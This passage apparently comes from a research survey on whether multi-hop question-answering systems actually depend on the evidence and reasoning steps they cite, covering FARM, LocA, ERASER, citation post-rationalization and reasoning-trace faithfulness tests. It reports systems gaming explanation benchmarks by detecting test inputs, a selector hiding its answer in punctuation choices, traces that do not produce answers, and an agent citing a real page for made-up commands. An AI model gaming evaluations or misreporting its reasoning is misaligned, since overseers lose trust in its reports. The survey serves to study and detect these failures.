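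This comparison also has an artifact, because the intact version contains two edited passages and the broken version only one. When Han and colleagues edited both passages in the broken version too, using another MuSiQue sample, the classifier's preference for the intact version rose from about 30% of pairs to 68%. So the classifier was more sensitive to the chain than it appeared in the first comparison. In the original comparison on a larger HotpotQA set, five of the six trained systems they examined still responded more to edits than to broken chains.

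A further HotpotQA test balanced the edits more carefully, with each edited passage appearing equally often in intact and broken sets, so a system could not succeed by rating the passages one at a time. All 11 systems did much better than chance, but a program that only checked whether a name in the first passage matched the title of the second got a perfect score. The results therefore show that the systems were sensitive to whether the names matched, which is necessary for following the chain, but not that they understood it.

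Han and colleagues also tried a scorer that rates how natural each passage's wording is, without comparing passages. It scored 0.997 in the ordinary comparison of 2,214 original and broken sets. If a benchmark reported only that comparison, the scorer would look almost perfect at judging whether evidence is sufficient.

Tao and colleagues' rebuilt questions are probably less vulnerable to this problem. A model has to give an answer, and the researchers insert both the correct path and the competing ones, so recognizing the inserted sentences does not reveal which answer is right. Recognizing them could still help a model ignore the original passages and focus on a few candidates.

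### What deletion cannot show

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that BNR measures whether a correct answer survives a deletion, not whether the model used the evidence internally. For example, two models may both have memorized who sings in Radiohead, but one takes the name from the passage when it is there, while the other always relies on memory. Both answer correctly after the deletion, so BNR does not distinguish between them.

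Tao and colleagues remove only one piece of evidence at a time, so redundant evidence also lowers BNR. A low rate therefore shows that a model did not need any single piece of evidence, not that it ignored the evidence.

A high rate is stronger evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show how the model used the fact. The model might have followed the intended chain or used the fact only to eliminate a competing answer. It might also have declined to answer because the evidence was incomplete, even though it could have recalled the missing fact. The rate also depends on the annotation, since Tao and colleagues delete the evidence that the benchmark's makers marked, which may not be the evidence the model would cite.

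## Does the answer depend on the facts the system cites?

The Behavioral Necessity Rate tests whether a model needs the evidence that annotators marked. Related tests remove the sentences that the system itself cited as its explanation. If the answer stays the same, it may have depended little on those sentences. These related tests don't need gold annotations, so they also work on wrong answers.

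Schuff and colleagues (2020) describe two ways an explanation can fail to match an answer. The system may use a fact without citing it, which they call a silent fact, or cite a fact without using it, which they call an unused fact. In the Ghanzi example, the sentence about the Kalahari's area is silent and the one about Ghanzi's size is unused. That system can only answer yes or no or copy words from the paragraphs, so it almost certainly took the figure from the sentence it did not cite.

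The researchers found both problems in HotpotQA's original baseline and in an improved 2019 version by Qi and colleagues. In these systems, one part of the network predicts the answer and another selects the supporting facts. Training compares each part's output with its own gold annotation and adds up the errors. It does not penalize the system for taking the answer from a sentence it did not select.

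### Removing the cited facts

The researchers' fact-removal score, FARM, compares the effects of removing cited and uncited sentences:

1. Run the system on the full context and record its answer.
2. Remove up to *k* cited sentences, starting with the one the system rated most relevant, and run it again.
3. Restore them, remove up to *k* uncited sentences, and run it again.

Let *c*_rel(*k*) be the share of questions on which the answer changes in step 2, and *c*_irr(*k*) the share on which it changes in step 3. Then:

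- FARM(*k*) = *c*_rel(*k*) ÷ (1 + *c*_irr(*k*))

An ideal system would always change its answer when its cited sentences are removed and never when the others are removed, so it would score 1. For the Qi baseline with *k* = 4, the answer changed on 77.06% of questions in step 2 and 16.39% in step 3. FARM(4) is therefore 0.7706 ÷ 1.1639 = 0.662. The researchers chose *k* = 4 as the largest number of gold facts for any question, but the Mother Love Bone question has five.

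FARM also works when a system wrongly answers that question with "Pearl Jam" and cites sentence 3. It checks whether the system still answers "Pearl Jam" without that sentence.

The formula penalizes instability only lightly. A system whose answer changes after any deletion has *c*_rel = *c*_irr = 1 and a FARM of 0.5. A system that changes its answer on half the questions when cited sentences are removed, and never when uncited ones are, also scores 0.5. Papers that report FARM should include the two rates, which are more informative than the combined score.

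### Locating the answer

The answer-location score, LocA, takes only one run. Let *A* be the total number of answers, *I* the number located inside a cited sentence, and *O* the number located in an uncited one:

- LocA = (*I*/*A*) ÷ (1 + *O*/*A*) = *I* ÷ (*A* + *O*)

Of the Qi baseline's answers, 67.48% were inside cited sentences and 11.55% were in uncited ones, so its LocA is 67.48 ÷ (100 + 11.55) = 0.605. The other 21% were in neither. Some of these came from article titles, which never count as supporting facts, and others were presumably yes-or-no answers, which have no location in the text.

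LocA would catch the Ghanzi explanation, but it only checks the last hop. A system that cited only the sentence about the Kalahari's area would get full credit, even though its explanation omits the fact that Ghanzi is in the Kalahari.

A system's answers can also appear in its cited sentences at a high rate without any link between the answers and the citations. *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction* (Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes PathFiD, a system that writes page titles and sentence markers before its answer. On HotpotQA, 90.3% of PathFiD's answers appeared in the sentences it cited, which the researchers treat as a measure of faithful grounding. They also tested FiD, an earlier system that cites nothing, and 90.8% of its answers appeared in the gold supporting sentences. FiD's answers could therefore be paired with a separate program that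 selects the gold sentences, and the rate would be about the same as PathFiD's.

### Training systems to use what they cite

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways to strengthen answer-explanation coupling, which is how closely the answer depends on the cited facts. One was their Select and Forget model, which encodes the context twice, once to select sentences and once to answer. After selecting the sentences, it sets the answering component's encodings of all other sentences to zero.

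This does not completely hide the uncited sentences. Removing up to four of them still changed the answer on 13.9% of questions. One likely reason is that the model encodes the whole context before hiding anything, so the encoding of a selected sentence can carry information from its neighbours. Removing a sentence can also change which others the model selects.

Their other method adds a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Let *p*_a be the probability the model gives to the correct answer and *p*_e its probability for the gold supporting facts. The term is:

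- J = *p*_a(1 − *p*_e)*c*₁ + (1 − *p*_a)[*p*_e*c*₂ + (1 − *p*_e)*c*₃]

A correct answer with the gold facts incurs no penalty. The constants set the penalties for a correct answer with other facts (*c*₁), a wrong answer with the gold facts (*c*₂), and a wrong answer with other facts (*c*₃). The aim was to stop rewarding the model for giving the gold explanation with an answer that the explanation does not support.

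The table shows the results on HotpotQA's distractor development set, in percent:

| System | Joint F1 | Support precision | Support recall | FARM(4) | LocA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original HotpotQA baseline | 41.12 | 69.86 | 72.90 | 50.08 | 44.78 |
| Qi baseline | 52.51 | 78.01 | 85.26 | 66.20 | 60.49 |
| Select and Forget | 50.71 | 78.84 | 85.45 | 75.54 | 70.60 |
| Qi baseline with added loss term | 49.66 | 66.79 | 93.26 | 73.32 | 67.92 |
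| Select and Forget with added loss term | 48.99 | 70.09 | 92.03 | 76.64 | 75.56 |

Compared with the Qi baseline, Select and Forget scores 9.3 points higher on FARM(4) and 10.1 points higher on LocA, but 1.8 points lower on joint F1 because it answers less accurately. Ranking by joint F1 would therefore favor the system whose answers depend less on its citations. Among the last four systems in the table, the one with the best FARM and LocA has the worst joint F1. This pattern doesn't always hold, since the Qi baseline beats the original baseline on every score. The researchers also ran a user study, which provides separate evidence on whether stronger coupling between answers and cited facts helps people.

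The improvement from Select and Forget is more convincing than that from the loss term. Select and Forget's support precision and recall are almost the same as the Qi baseline's, so it did not improve its scores by citing more sentences. The loss term raised recall by eight points and lowered precision by eleven, which suggests that the model was citing more sentences.

The constants may explain why. The best values the researchers found for the Qi baseline were 4.96, 2.02 and 3.10. With these values, a wrong answer is penalised less with the gold facts than with other facts, but coupling requires the opposite. They also make the term fall whenever *p*_e rises, so it pushes the model towards the gold facts whatever its answer is. The researchers also chose the values using the percentage of answers inside cited sentences, which is the numerator of LocA.

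### Measuring confidence

FARM counts a deletion only if it changes the answer. If a system's confidence in "Malfunkshun" falls from 0.95 to 0.55 without its cited sentences and no other answer overtakes it, FARM records no effect. The ERASER measures use the probability itself, so comprehensiveness would be 0.40 here. ERASER's sufficiency measure also tests whether the cited text alone is enough to support the model's answer, which FARM does not test.

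Some methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting sentences. For these, DeYoung and colleagues remove the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the changes in the model's confidence. They also report results for random scores, because removing enough text may lower a model's confidence no matter which words are removed.

One of their comparisons shows that agreement with annotators can reveal little about whether an answer depends on the cited facts. It uses MultiRC, a set of questions that each require several sentences to answer. The model and its answers stayed the same, and only the method of scoring the words changed. Attention scores come from weights inside the model, while LIME estimates scores by altering the input many times and observing the predictions.

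| Word scores | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

Attention agrees best with the words people marked, but deleting its top words affects the model hardly more than deleting random ones.

*SelfCite* (2025) turns the same two ideas into a training reward for language models that cite. For a sentence *r*, a context *C* and the cited sentences *E*, the necessity score is log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*). The sufficiency score is log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*). When they are added, the terms for the full context cancel out:

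- Reward = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

The reward is high when the model would readily write the sentence from the cited text alone but not from everything else.

### Redundant evidence

Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that FARM's ideal case assumes no redundancy. The HotpotQA question that mentions *The Mist* and *The Green Mile* has redundancy, because either film identifies Frank Darabont as the director. If a system cites both sentences, removing one doesn't change the answer, so FARM(1) misses the dependence, but FARM(2) can detect it. If the system cites only the sentence on *The Mist*, no value of *k* reveals the dependence, because the sentence on *The Green Mile* stays in the context. FARM then treats the citation as unused even if the system relied on it.

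Comprehensiveness has the same weakness, but sufficiency does not, because the sentence on *The Mist* still identifies Darabont when the model sees it alone. A good sufficiency score with a poor comprehensiveness score can therefore mean that the evidence is redundant, not that the explanation is false. Parametric knowledge has the same effect as an uncited copy of the evidence, except that evaluators cannot delete it.

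### Unnatural inputs

Deletion can also produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher tests it by replacing each word with a blank marker. The model never saw the marker in training, so its prediction depends largely on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. The score would reflect those factors, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned.

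Their remedy is to include training examples with most of the words removed, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. This is a good option for researchers who train their own systems, but it doesn't help when testing an existing model, because retraining produces a different one.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far a system could exploit ERASER's scoring. They trained a detector to recognize whether an input was a complete text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. Their system used the original model for complete texts and, for the other two, set its confidence to whatever would give the best ERASER score.

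On movie reviews, this manipulation raised comprehensiveness for attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or highlights on the complete reviews. Even random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the manipulation. An ordinary system would not be designed to inflate its scores this way, but one trained to maximize them could learn something similar.

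FARM probably has less of this problem because it removes a few whole sentences from ten paragraphs, leaving ordinary prose. A sufficiency test on HotpotQA would produce less natural input, since it would cut the ten paragraphs to two or three sentences.

### Yes-or-no answers

LocA cannot assess yes-or-no answers, and FARM underestimates how much they depend on the evidence. Suppose a system relies completely on its cited sentences and guesses at random without them. About half its guesses will match its original answers, so *c*_rel will be about 0.5 instead of 1.

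Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, met a similar difficulty with legal questions. They kept the facts of a human rights case fixed and asked language models whether it violated Article 8 of the European Convention, on private life, or Article 3, on torture. Between 31.0% and 58.6% of verdicts changed with the article, depending on the model. However, "no violation" can be correct for both articles, so an unchanged verdict does not show that a model ignored the article. The researchers therefore added cases where the two correct verdicts differ. As a control, they reworded the question without changing its meaning, which alone changed 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts.

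The same approach would suit HotpotQA's comparison questions. A researcher could change Iron Maiden's nationality from British to Australian in the sentence that gives it, instead of deleting the sentence. A system that uses the sentence should then answer that Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country.

When there are only two possible answers, a system's answer can depend completely on the cited text even if that text doesn't support it. DeYoung and colleagues consider a system faithful by construction if one component selects text and another answers from that text alone. But Hsia and colleagues point out that the selector could compute the answer itself and encode it in the selection, for example by selecting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Deleting the full stop would then change the answer, although the full stop doesn't support it. A dependence test therefore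 needs a separate check that the cited text supports the answer.

### Citing every sentence

A system that cites its entire context can do very well on all these measures. If every answer lies in some sentence of the context, the system's LocA is a perfect 1. Some HotpotQA answers do not lie in any sentence, but the strategy would still score well there. If the Qi baseline kept its answers and relevance ratings but cited everything, *I* would rise to 79.03 and *O* would fall to 0. Its LocA would then be 0.790, higher than that of any system Schuff and colleagues built.

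Citing every sentence would also improve FARM, because *c*_irr would be 0 with no uncited sentences to remove. Removing the four top-rated sentences should change at least as many answers as before, so FARM(4) would be about 0.77 or higher, against 0.766 for the best system in the table. The ERASER measures would also reward citing everything, since keeping only the cited text would leave the input unchanged and removing it would leave the model with only the question. The *SelfCite* reward would also be high unless training limited the number of citations.

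Joint F1 does penalize this strategy, because support precision would fall sharply. Precision is therefore worth reporting next to FARM and LocA, even though it depends on imperfect annotations. DeYoung and colleagues avoid the problem without comparing individual sentences. When they turn word scores into an explanation, they set its length to the average length of the human explanations for that dataset.

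### Citations added after the answer

Many current systems search for documents and have a language model write an answer with numbered citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally affected the statement. When a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees, the paper calls this post-rationalization.

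*An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues, 2025) uses "faithful" differently. It tests methods meant to keep a model faithful to what it retrieves, but it measures answer accuracy and retrieval, not whether the answers depend on the retrieved text. One method raised Qwen2-7B's answer F1 on HotpotQA from 19.5 to 28.5. It also raised the share of questions on which the model finished in the required format from 47.9% to 74.5%, which could account for much of the gain.

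To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues took short statements that Command R+ had cited, added them to other documents, and asked the questions again. When the model repeated a statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random and 57% of the time if the model had rated it relevant but had not cited it.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there.

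A further control measures how often the model would cite the altered passage without the planted words. This matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. The control rate for these is 100%, so although between 79% and 90% were still cited somewhere in the new answer after planting, this does not show that the planted words caused the citations. For retrieved passages that the model had not cited for the statement, the control rate is zero. The citation followed the planted words for 14.0% of statements on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, and for 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses ordinary web pages.

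The test shows that shared wording can lead a model to cite a passage, but these rates do not measure how many of the original citations were unfaithful, because the model may still have used the Ledger article to answer. Conversely, a model that answered from memory could keep citing the Ledger article because it is the best match. Khan and Bhuyan also note that citing the altered passage might count as following the prompt, since the prompt asks for answers from the passages and the altered passage now contains the words. They did not check the flagged cases by hand.

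Rewarding correct answers does not seem to solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. On Natural Questions, the agents' citations followed the planted words for 12.8% to 14.7% of statements. The only statistically clear difference on the main measure was a three-point increase for one agent on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages even though they had been trained to search for their own.

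van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what triggers a citation. They ran it on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation. An important signal was whether something named in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. This suggests that citing can run in parallel with answering, at least in this model on single-fact questions.

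On 6,808 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, the same model answered about 55% correctly but cited exactly the required documents only 0.1% of the time. Amplifying the components involved in citing by 20% raised that rate to 2.4%. Some failures were only formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of a number in brackets.

Stronger models also leave documents out of their citations. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) tested 18 models on MuSiQue and scored citations separately for correctly answered questions. It limited how many citations counted per question, so a model could not gain by citing everything. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an evidence recall of 87.0% on the questions it answered correctly, compared with 100% on questions that needed only one document.

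The missing documents may be silent facts, but GPT-5.2 may also have skipped a hop or used a fact it learned in training. In that case, an incomplete citation would be more faithful than a complete one. Buchmann and Gurevych avoid this conflict by asking for corroborative attribution, which is evidence that lets a reader verify the answer, even if the model had already learned it in training. A user checking who sings in Radiohead needs this kind of evidence. They distinguish it from contributive attribution, which identifies the text that influenced the output and which a developer needs to find out why a model gave the wrong singer.

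Dependence is harder to trace when several models pass work to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines research systems in which some agents search and take notes and another writes the report. In one case, an agent made up a procedure for scheduling Google cloud computing resources, including commands, and cited a real page of Google's documentation that did not contain those commands. The next agent summarized the notes in vaguer language and kept the citation. Someone who checked the summary against the notes would find nothing wrong, because the summary did depend on the notes. They would find the error only by comparing the original claim with the cited page.

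## Do a language model's written steps support and produce its answer?

Unlike a citation, which only points to a text, a reasoning trace makes claims of its own. These claims may be false, the trace may leave out a step, and the model may not follow the trace when it gives its answer. A reader can judge whether the steps justify the answer by comparing the trace with the evidence. Testing whether the steps produced the answer, a property called faithfulness, usually requires an experiment on the model.

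### Three links from evidence to answer

Chu and colleagues divide justification into three links:

- Evidence to step: the evidence and the earlier steps support each step that makes a substantive claim.
- Question to trace: the trace pursues what the question asks for.
- Trace to answer: the claims in the trace, taken as true, establish the answer that the model submits.

Let ℓₜ be 1 if the evidence and earlier steps support step *t*, and 0 otherwise. Let *A* be 1 if the trace pursues the question's target, and *C* be 1 if it establishes the submitted answer. Then:

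- Local soundness: *L* = ℓ₁ × ℓ₂ × … × ℓₙ, for a trace with *n* substantive steps
- Global sufficiency: *G* = *A* × *C*

A single unsupported step makes *L* equal to 0. If *L* = 1 and *G* = 0, every step is supported but the trace as a whole does not justify the answer. Chu and colleagues call this the local-global gap.

Qwen3-8B was asked whether *Please Give* or *Moonstruck* has the director who was born first, and its trace supports a different answer from the one it gave. The first four steps give the directors and their birth years, and the passages support them. The fifth step, that Jewison was born before Holofcener, follows from those four, so *L* = 1. The trace compares birth dates, as the question requires, so *A* = 1. But the model answered *Please Give* instead of Jewison's *Moonstruck*, so *C* = 0 and *G* = 0. More evidence would not help, because the trace already contains everything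 needed for the right answer.

A trace can also be accurate but answer the wrong question. A model asked for the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter might correctly identify the Earl's father and then name the father's mother. The passages would support both steps, and the answer would follow from them, but *A* would be 0.

To measure how often such failures happen, Chu and colleagues sampled 1,300 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Two screeners kept only the questions whose passages support a single answer that matches the gold one, and a third settled disagreements. They rejected 67 of 400 questions from HotpotQA, 22 of 300 from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 345 of 600 from MuSiQue. The MuSiQue share is about four times the 14.2% that Kwon and colleagues' program flagged, partly because the screeners also rejected ambiguous questions.

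Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B each answered the remaining 866 questions, giving 2,598 responses. Two annotators labelled each response, and another person settled their disagreements. The annotators judged the steps before seeing the model's answer. They then judged whether the steps established that answer before seeing the gold answer. This order made a wrong answer less likely to bias their judgement of the reasoning.

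| Locally sound | Globally sufficient | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,914 |
| Yes | No | 145 |
| No | Yes | 371 |
| No | No | 168 |

The 145 responses in the gap are 5.6% of the total but nearly half of the 313 that were not globally sufficient. In 69 of the 145, the trace established the gold answer but the model submitted a different one, as in the film example. Another 51 pursued the wrong target, and the remaining 25 left out something needed to reach the gold answer.

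Ordinary answer scoring would have caught most of these failures, because 132 of the 145 responses gave a wrong answer. Right answers with faulty traces are a bigger problem for a benchmark. The models gave 2,114 correct answers, but only 1,914 responses had all three links intact, so at least 200 correct answers (9.5%) came with a faulty trace. Most of those traces contained an unsupported step. The rate may be lower for stronger models, since the largest model in the study has 32 billion parameters and all three models answered without extended thinking.

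The two annotators agreed on whether the trace established the answer for 97.7% of responses. About 94% of the labels were "yes", so they would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.80 for whether the trace established the answer, 0.74 for whether the trace pursued the question, and 0.73 for whether a step had support.

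### Checking steps automatically

Human annotation on this scale is slow, so researchers would like a program to do it. Chu and colleagues tried RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore, three existing tools that check claims against evidence. They set each tool's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 5% of the 1,914 reliable responses. The best tool caught 40.8% of the responses with unsupported steps, but none caught more than 11.0% of the 145 responses in the gap. The tools mostly check whether the evidence supports each step, and in those 145 responses it does. In the film example, such a tool would find five well-supported steps.

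Two further judges did better on the failures they were meant to detect. One was given only the question and the trace, and detected 66.7% of the gap cases in which the trace pursued the wrong target. The other was also given the answer, and detected 56.5% of those in which the model's answer differed from the trace's conclusion. Each missed more than half of the 145 gap cases overall. The judge that was given the answer detected 62, at a threshold that could also flag up to 95 reliable responses. It could help a person decide which traces to read, but could not replace human review.

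Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGap*, built a checker for traces in which the model searches for evidence as it goes. It sorts faulty steps into three types:

- Contradicted claim: the step conflicts with the evidence or concerns the wrong relation.
- Irrelevant evidence: the evidence is about something else.
- Missing bridge: the evidence is about the right thing but does not establish the claim.

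A language model checks whether the step has the right target and picks out a quotation meant to support the claim. A smaller model, trained to detect when one sentence entails another, then checks whether the quotation does support it.

One question asks where the designer of the Peter and Paul Fortress died. The retrieved passage says the fortress is the original citadel of St. Petersburg and that Domenico Trezzini designed it. A model that answered "Saint Petersburg" would be right, but the checker labels the step a missing bridge because the passage does not say where Trezzini died.

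Ji and colleagues tested StepGap on 82 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered in a total of 181 steps. The model answered only 13 correctly, and StepGap flagged a gap in 12 of those. The researchers suggest that many correct answers are lucky, meaning that the retrieved evidence does not fully support them, but they also count these 12 cases as false positives. They attribute some of StepGap's false alarms to comparison questions, where the conclusion needs several passages but the checker tests each passage separately.

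StepGap flagged 12 of the 13 correct answers, but this sample is very small. Even if StepGap made no mistakes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 99%. False alarms are a more serious problem. By the human labels, 71% of the steps that StepGap flagged had a gap, and it found 73% of all the gaps, which implies that it also flags roughly two in five sound steps. A trace with two sound steps would then have a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of at least one flag, so StepGap might have flagged about eight of the 13 correct answers even if all their traces were sound. It also flagged a smaller share of the wrong answers (56 of 69) than of the correct ones.

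The 9.5% from Chu and colleagues is a better estimate of how often a correct answer has a faulty trace, at least when the model has all the evidence. The rate could well be higher for Qwen2.5-7B, which had to find its own evidence.

StepGap's agreement with people is weak. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.704 between the two annotators but only 0.284 between StepGap and the final human labels. The annotators agreed less about missing bridges, where their kappa was 0.43. Whether a bridge is missing can depend on how strict the reader is. For example, one question asks how many passengers the airline operating in Whitehorse, Yukon, handled in 2012, and the evidence says that the terminal handled 294,000. StepGap counts this as support, and Ji and colleagues agree because only one commercial airline operates from the terminal, but a strict reader would say that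 this fact is itself a missing bridge.

On another 1,000 steps, StepGap had an F1 of 0.88 against labels from a second run of a checker with the same design, which shows consistency but doesn't establish accuracy.

Scoring a checker by question can also hide false alarms. Suppose evaluators count a success whenever the checker flags any step of a wrong answer, and a checker flags every step it sees. If a share *w* of the answers is wrong, its recall is 1 and its precision is *w*, so:

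- F1 = 2*w* ÷ (1 + *w*)

In this sample *w* is 69/82, or 0.84, so the useless checker has an F1 of 0.91, higher than StepGap's 0.81. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend scoring individual steps.

Kwon and colleagues' SAFE checks each step while the model is still writing. Every step that states a fact must correspond to one entity-relation-entity triple. A separate verifier, trained from Qwen3-8B, receives the question, ten passages and the steps so far. It checks first for procedural errors such as repetition, then for entities or relations that the passages do not support, then for invalid inferences. If it finds an error, it returns a diagnosis and guidance, and the model tries again.

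In one example, a model had to choose which film's director died earlier, *Her Honor, the Governor* or *Un'estate ai Caraibi*. It began with the date of Chester Withey's death, which is in the passages, but it had not yet established that Withey directed either film. When the model checked its own steps, it accepted this one and eventually answered "Chester Withey" instead of the film's title. SAFE's verifier rejected the step and returned feedback to identify the director first, and the model then named the right film. A tool that only looked for the claim in the passages would have accepted the step.

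Across five models and three benchmarks, average accuracy was 76.7% without verification, 75.2% when models checked themselves and 85.6% with SAFE. The higher accuracy is only indirect evidence that the verifier's judgements are right, and Kwon and colleagues did not compare them with people's. The verifier's guidance can also help the model solve the question, for instance by specifying what to look for next. With Gemma-3-12B, accuracy was 77.8% without verification, 81.9% when the verifier returned only its diagnosis and 85.5% when it returned only its guidance. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having a second model work on the problem.

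### Where chains break

Of the errors that SAFE detected, 59.0% were in the first three steps, partly because fewer traces reach the later steps. Nearly two-thirds of the errors were procedural. A repeated or irrelevant step, for example, can make a trace longer without making it unsound.

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, located failures by asking about each hop separately. Their benchmark has 967 four-hop questions, which combine parts of MuSiQue questions with single-hop questions that a language model wrote. Annotators checked each single-hop question and its answer against Wikipedia. One asks which political party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968. That number is how many different three-member committees one can form from seven people. The steps are:

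1. Bernard Shaw wrote *Candida*.
2. Shaw was a citizen of Ireland.
3. Seven people can form 35 different three-member committees.
4. The Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, in 1933, is Fine Gael.

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote out their reasoning and chose from four options at each step. They were 91.7% to 96.3% accurate on each of the first three steps, but only 78.4% to 80.1% accurate on the fourth. The questions have fixed answers, so this evaluation does not need a judge.

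Errors carried over from earlier steps explain only a small part of the drop. Models answering directly got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time when they had to build on their own earlier answers, and 28.3% of the time when they were given the correct ones. The fourth step itself seems harder, perhaps because it often has to combine two earlier results.

Gu and colleagues also found that even when models answered all four single-hop questions correctly, they got the full question right only about 60% of the time without written reasoning. Writing out the steps added 21.9 points. When a model got three of the four wrong, writing out the steps made almost no difference. Written steps therefore seem to help models combine facts they already know. However, these tests score answers to separate questions, not the steps in a model's own trace, so they cannot show whether a particular trace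 is sound.

Later steps have a further disadvantage when a system has to search for evidence. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* examined a system that breaks each MuSiQue question into smaller ones and retrieves three passages for each. A language model judged that the passages retrieved so far contained the needed fact at 68.5% of first hops, 43.7% of second hops, 30.7% of third hops and 18.5% of fourth hops. The system often cannot search for a later fact until it has identified the entity the fact is about, so one failed search can lead to another.

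The judge agreed with people on 92% of 200 cases, split evenly between its two labels. Chance agreement would be 50%, so:

- Kappa = (0.92 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.84

This is far better than StepGap's 0.284, probably because it is easier to decide whether passages answer a simple question than whether they support every part of a reasoning step. In 12 of the 16 disagreements, the judge missed a fact that people found.

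The study's figure of 27.3% for steps that had the gold passage but not the necessary fact includes steps whose gold passage was left over from an earlier search. Counting only passages found by each hop's own search lowers the figure to 598 steps, or about 9%, and it stays near 9% at every hop. The decline at later hops therefore comes from failing to find the passage. Some of the remaining 9% are judge errors, but other steps probably did lack the necessary fact, given how many MuSiQue questions the screeners in Chu and colleagues' study rejected.

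A smaller program trained on the judge's labels flagged steps where the required fact seemed to be missing. The system answered 68.7% of questions correctly when the program flagged no steps, and 38.8% when it flagged three. Some of the correct answers with flagged steps may reflect mistaken flags, but the model could also have supplied missing facts from memory.

### Changing the steps and watching the answer

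Researchers test whether a model's written steps produced its answer by cutting the steps short, corrupting them or replacing them, then checking whether the answer changes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) cites two 2023 studies as early work in this area. Turpin and colleagues biased models' answers with features of the prompt that the models did not mention in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues truncated or corrupted the reasoning. More recent studies apply these tests to multi-hop questions.

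Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models write traces for HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions, then altered or removed the traces before the models answered. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, removing the trace changed 44.8% of the answers, while removing all the evidence and keeping the trace changed 24.0%. Removing the trace had a larger effect than removing the evidence in eight of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro on HotpotQA, removing the trace changed 23.9% of the answers and removing the evidence changed 6.9%.

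Most of the benefit came from the trace's last line. Given only that line, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B had exact-match scores within two points of their scores with the full trace. When the researchers replaced the gold answer in some traces with the title of a distractor passage, between 39.9% and 63.6% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the size of the Qwen3 model.

These results show that models rely on the conclusion they have written, but not that the earlier steps led to it. A model could reach an answer internally, write plausible steps, state the answer in the last line and then copy it. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the new answer out of the altered trace. In *RFEval* (2026), the instructions for writing misleading traces for logic problems forbid stating or hinting at the final answer.

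Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the trace and the evidence disagree. They made a second version of each question's evidence by changing the answer throughout, for example by giving Jimmy Fallon a different birthplace. A model wrote a trace from each version. The researchers then paired each trace with the other version of the evidence and asked for an answer in one of two ways. In continuation, the trace was part of the model's own thinking and the answer came straight after it. In a separate call, the model received a new request containing the trace and then the evidence, and answered without further thinking.

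The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the trace added when it agreed with the evidence, and how often the answer followed the evidence when the two conflicted:

| Model and benchmark | Gain from trace, continuation | Gain from trace, separate call | Followed evidence, continuation | Followed evidence, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 4.7 | 4.7 | 24.0% | 78.0% |
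| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 5.2 | 8.3 | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 6.6 | 3.7 | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 14.4 | 19.0 | 9.5% | 59.5% |
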